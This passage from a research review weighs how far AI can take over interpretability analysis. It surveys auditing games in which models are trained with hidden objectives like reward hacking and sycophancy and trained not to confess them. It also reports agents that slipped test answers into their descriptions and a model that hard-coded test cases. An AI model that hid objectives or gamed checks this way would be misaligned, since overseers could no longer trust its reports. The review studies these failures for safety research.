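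The ranking by EAP-IG also limits what the policy can find. Khadka had to leave out induction because its circuit was too spread out to fit within the 3,000 connections. Within that limit, the policy improved on the ranking. Its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked connections on nine of ten behaviours.

This comparison and the reward both use faithfulness. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness is sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits that a search has already produced. They didn't test MechRL, but its policy could learn to select the worse circuit for the same reason.

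## Whether AI analysis can replace human analysis

People still chose the networks and tasks for HyVE, MechRL and the agent from Haklay and colleagues, and decided what would count as success. Researchers disagree about how much of this work AI systems could take over, and whether they should.

The boldest view is that AI could do the whole analysis. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, think agents may come to do the vast majority of data-science work, and they design statistical tools for agents, rather than people, to read. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for better ways to train language models. Starting from human ideas didn't improve the systems' results, so the team suggests that such systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Neither team claims that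 AI can already work out a network's algorithm unaided.

Barez and colleagues want AI to assist human investigators, not replace them. In the workflow they propose, automated tools find candidate features and circuits, rank them, draft explanations and run routine checks. People set the scope, review a sample of the explanations, look into failures and draw the conclusions.

Others care about human understanding for its own sake. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that powerful AI will be so central to the economy and national security that he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how it works. Bau Lab's interpretability course notes, *Week 10*, call human studies the gold standard for validating findings.

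Barez and colleagues and Amodei would both keep people involved, but for different reasons. A more reliable checker could replace people if their role is to catch mistakes, but not if the aim is for people to understand the system. Amodei doesn't object to delegating the labour, though. He describes how Anthropic used AI to label features because there were far too many for people to label.

### The argument for letting AI propose and others check

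The case for dividing the work this way rests on three premises:

1. Checking a proposed match between a network and an algorithm is easier than finding one.
2. The explanation is short enough for a person to read.
3. The result of the check doesn't depend on who proposed the match.

If all three hold, AI systems can do the searching, and people only have to check what they find.

The hand-built same-or-different network shows why the premise about checking is plausible. There are 50 ways to assign B1 and B2 to separate groups of the four units in its first hidden layer. With 16 units there would be about 43 million, and allowing rotations would add infinitely many more. But as long as the inputs are four 0s and 1s, testing B1 under any one assignment takes 256 interchanges, regardless of the number of units.

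However, this covers only claims that a particular match passes a particular test. Claims that something is absent are much harder to check. You can confirm that a circuit computes XOR by running it on all four inputs, but to confirm that nothing else in the network computes XOR, you have to search the rest of the network. Many safety claims are of this kind, such as that a model has no hidden objective or no second route to a dangerous behaviour.

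An easy check can be unreliable. With a flexible enough alignment map, even untrained language models passed every interchange test on the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to work out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, getting a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Amodei, apparently describing the same game, reports that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

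This is good evidence that people can find a planted objective, and some evidence that interpretability helps. But with only four teams, it's hard to say how much the tools contributed. A team could also win by naming the objective without explaining how the model computes anything.

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents audit the same model, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model then received a weaker or a stronger form of training not to admit the behaviour.

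The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model it was auditing and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if another language model judged any guess correct. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

The auditor won 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many openings for a text, and the audited model continued them outside its usual chat format. The next two best tools also relied on varied prompts, and none of the three examined the model's internals.

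Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which steered the model towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted time investigating.

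Reading activations did help with some behaviours. One set of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For the easiest of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But two of the tools that used only prompts reached 15.

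In other cases the auditor had the right clue and didn't use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the auditor mostly asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one.

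That fits the premise about checking, but the experiment measured only how often the auditor found the behaviour. The auditor also had ten guesses, so in a real audit somebody would still have to work out which one was right. They could test guesses about a hidden behaviour by prompting the model, but testing a claim about a mechanism would require interventions and controls.

The games may also make interpretability tools look better than they are. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the subject. A flaw that developed during ordinary training might be harder to detect. Even with this possible advantage, tools based on activations did worse than the best prompting tools, though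 a stronger auditor might have used the activation tools better.

### Asking a model about another model's activations

Activation oracles would be very useful to an automated analyst, which could query them about an activation in plain English instead of designing an experiment. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reported state-of-the-art performance in an evaluation based mainly on four auditing tasks, such as uncovering secret knowledge, but some later results are less encouraging.

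Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, if a model gives oddly cautious advice to someone who mentions being a student, the system could remove that detail and check whether the advice changes.

They then tested whether other agents could predict the results of these edits. Each agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript, the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues chose three such tools, including activation oracles, because each had helped in earlier auditing games. Agents with the tools predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

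This is a fairly direct test of whether the tools help an agent explain behaviour outside the games. It doesn't show that activations contain nothing useful. The agents had few calls and couldn't intervene on the activations, and a capable agent may get most of what it needs from the transcript. The agents also had to predict the effect of changing a prompt, which they could do correctly without explaining the mechanism.

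*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that oracles would still be useful for interpretability even if text-only methods matched them on every task. A researcher may want to know whether a particular activation contains a certain piece of information, which can't be determined from the text. In one of the paper's tests, an oracle matched a text-only method when it received activations from about 20 positions and did better with 50.

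This defence works only if the oracle's answers are about the activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that one publicly released set of oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made things up when asked for detail. In many of their apparent successes, the oracles may have just recovered the words near the activation and paraphrased them. Such an answer can be correct without revealing anything the model has computed. If it is also vague, no test could count against it, so checking it is no easier than finding it.

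### Explanations too long to read

Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. A person checking one feature label a minute would need about 250 years of full-time work to check 30 million.

Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, such as 5%. That would still take one person over 12 years, but a much smaller sample would be enough to estimate how often the labels are wrong. They also say that the sample should cover different kinds of feature and levels of difficulty, and that reviewers shouldn't know which labels the automated checks have flagged or verified.

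Sampling is much worse at finding rare mistakes. If ten of the 30 million labels are dangerously wrong, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Having an AI system summarize the labels doesn't solve this, because the reader then has to trust that the summary leaves out nothing important.

A fixed test doesn't require anyone to read the explanation. A computer can run interchange interventions for an algorithm with thousands of variables, or verify a proof that no person could follow. The premise about length therefore matters only if people do the checking. But people who rely on fixed tests may know that an explanation is accurate without understanding it.

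### Explanations written for agents

Singh and colleagues deliberately design for a machine reader. They had coding agents invent statistical models that predict a number from a table of data. Each design received one score for the accuracy of its predictions and another for how well GPT-4o could answer questions about it from a printed description. For example, the description might be

y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01

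and the question might be what the model predicts when x0 is 2 and the others are 0. The answer is 5.97. There were 200 tests of this kind, including harder ones such as finding the input that would give a certain output. The researchers used 43 tests during the design process and kept the other 157 for afterwards.

Existing models were usually either accurate or easy to read. The most accurate, TabPFN, passed only 17% of the tests in the second set. One of the new designs, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate and passed 71%.

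The new designs also helped agents analyse data. Four agents answered research questions about 13 datasets, and GPT-4o compared their work with analyses by human experts. Access to the new designs raised the agents' scores by 8% to 73%, with the largest gain for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pointing the agents to two existing packages of interpretable models helped much less.

Singh and colleagues didn't test whether people could understand the descriptions. People probably could in many cases, since the agents often relied on short equations with few variables. The bigger worry is that a description can differ from the model it describes. HingeEBM prints a single slope for each variable but predicts with a more detailed formula in which the slope can change. A person or agent who trusts the printed equation will sometimes be wrong.

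It's unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. Singh and colleagues could change a model to make it easier to describe, much as Gao and colleagues did with sparse training, but someone explaining an existing language model has to describe the network as it is.

### Whether it matters who proposed the explanation

Some of the designs in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* did well on the 43 tests and much worse on the other 157. When Singh and colleagues looked at these designs, they found that the descriptions often contained answers to the 43 tests, even though the agents had instructions not to do this.

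The result of checking an explanation can depend on what its proposer knew about the check. This is a problem for tests on a sample of inputs but not for proofs, because a proven lower bound on a network's accuracy holds no matter who wrote the proof. Suppose a false explanation has a 1% chance of passing a test. An agent that tries 1,000 false explanations and reports the ones that pass will report about ten. Human researchers can do the same, but agents can do it much faster.

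An AI agent can keep revising its explanation of a network until the explanation passes a test. A new test that the agent hasn't seen solves much of this problem, provided the agent can't keep revising until it passes that one too. The agent might also mislead people on purpose, which is another reason for someone else to choose the test.

The checker's independence also matters. Many studies use one language model to judge another's explanations. If both were trained on similar text, they may accept the same wrong explanation. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of wrong explanations. All three will miss the same explanation only 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if their errors are identical.

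More generally, averaging the scores of n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ reduces random error only as much as averaging the scores of this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents, cites work by Guneet Kohli on correlated errors among language models that act as judges. When the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.44, nine judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

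Singh and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of judge. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. This suggests that the scores don't reflect one model's quirks, but it can't rule out errors that all three share. Interventions are a more independent check because the network's output after an interchange doesn't depend on any judge's assessment, though someone still has to choose which interventions to run.

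### Research with and without a fixed score

Chen and colleagues had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The systems proposed training methods and data, and benchmarks measured whether the failures became less common without much loss of general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures. These methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

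This result is impressive, but it isn't interpretability, because a method that makes a model deceive people less often doesn't explain why the model deceived them. The AI researchers also had a score that showed whether an idea had worked, which someone studying a network's algorithm often lacks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect that data has changed when using TabPFN. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference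 submission.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems without help. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but gave up on them after small or badly designed experiments. They then wrote up the negative results with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly.

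One of the rejected conclusions was about a model's internals. The agent tried a few signals from inside TabPFN, found that none of them worked, and concluded that there were no useful signals. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had tested too few signals to conclude that none were useful.

An AI reviewer had raised nearly the same objection, noting that the negative result covered only six hand-designed statistics. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

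Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would support the premise about checking. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Researchers would need to include good papers to find out whether AI reviewers can recognize them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew an AI had written the submissions. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results fits the finding in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that letting an agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent improvement.

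Once a researcher has chosen an algorithm and a layer, finding the rotation with the highest IIA is a search with a fixed score, which makes it more like Chen and colleagues' tasks. Choosing the algorithm, thinking of rival explanations and deciding which controls to run are more like the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at. Even where there is a fixed score, it is only useful if it rewards the right thing, and faithfulness scores don't always do that.

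### Whether understanding can be delegated

If the aim is for people to understand a network, an AI system's understanding can't replace theirs, just as a person doesn't learn a proof by having someone else read it. But whether people need to understand every network depends on what the understanding is for.

If the analysis is meant to find faults, a reliable test might be enough. Amodei says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. An automated system could in principle do this even if nobody understood how each problem arose.

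Other purposes require a human reader. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. An applicant can't learn from a test result why the lender refused the loan. People also have to decide what counts as a fault, and they can't do this well for a mechanism they don't understand at all. So some human understanding seems necessary, but probably not of all 30 million features.

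Researchers can also test whether an explanation gives people understanding. Bau Lab describes a study in which Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person. They kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four then did better on new positions.

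The study only compared four players before and after, so practice could explain some of their improvement. But it shows that AI can do much of the searching and selecting while a person still learns something. Researchers could run a similar test for circuits by asking people to predict the results of interventions before and after reading an explanation. A second group should read a plausible but false explanation, because readers often think they understand something when they don't.

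### Which steps could be handed over

Evidence that AI can automate one step of an analysis may be only weak evidence that it can automate another. Barez and colleagues warn that a mistake in an automated step can spread to every feature the system analyses. They recommend testing such systems on features whose explanations people already know, and treating their output as hypotheses until it passes human or causal checks.

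| Step | Who does it now | What would justify handing it over |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question, the inputs and the standard of match | People | Experts judge agents' choices to be as good as their own on unpublished questions |
| Propose an algorithm | Mostly people, with agents making proposals in experiments | Agents' proposals correctly predict behaviour on new kinds of input, in networks nobody has explained before |
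| Find the circuit or alignment | Software, within limits that people set | The software recovers known mechanisms and finds nothing convincing in untrained networks |
| Label components | Language models for large numbers of features, people for many published circuits | Labels pass causal tests and tests for false positives, and experts find few errors in a blind sample |
| Design the tests and controls | Mostly people, with agents designing some | Agents' tests reject false explanations as reliably as experts' tests do |
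| Run the tests | Software and, increasingly, agents | Someone else can rerun the code and get the same results |
| Judge the explanation | People, or language models in many benchmarks | The judge accepts good explanations as well as rejecting bad ones, and doesn't share the proposer's errors |
| Decide whether to rely on it | People | Accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because people would also have to agree to give up the decision |
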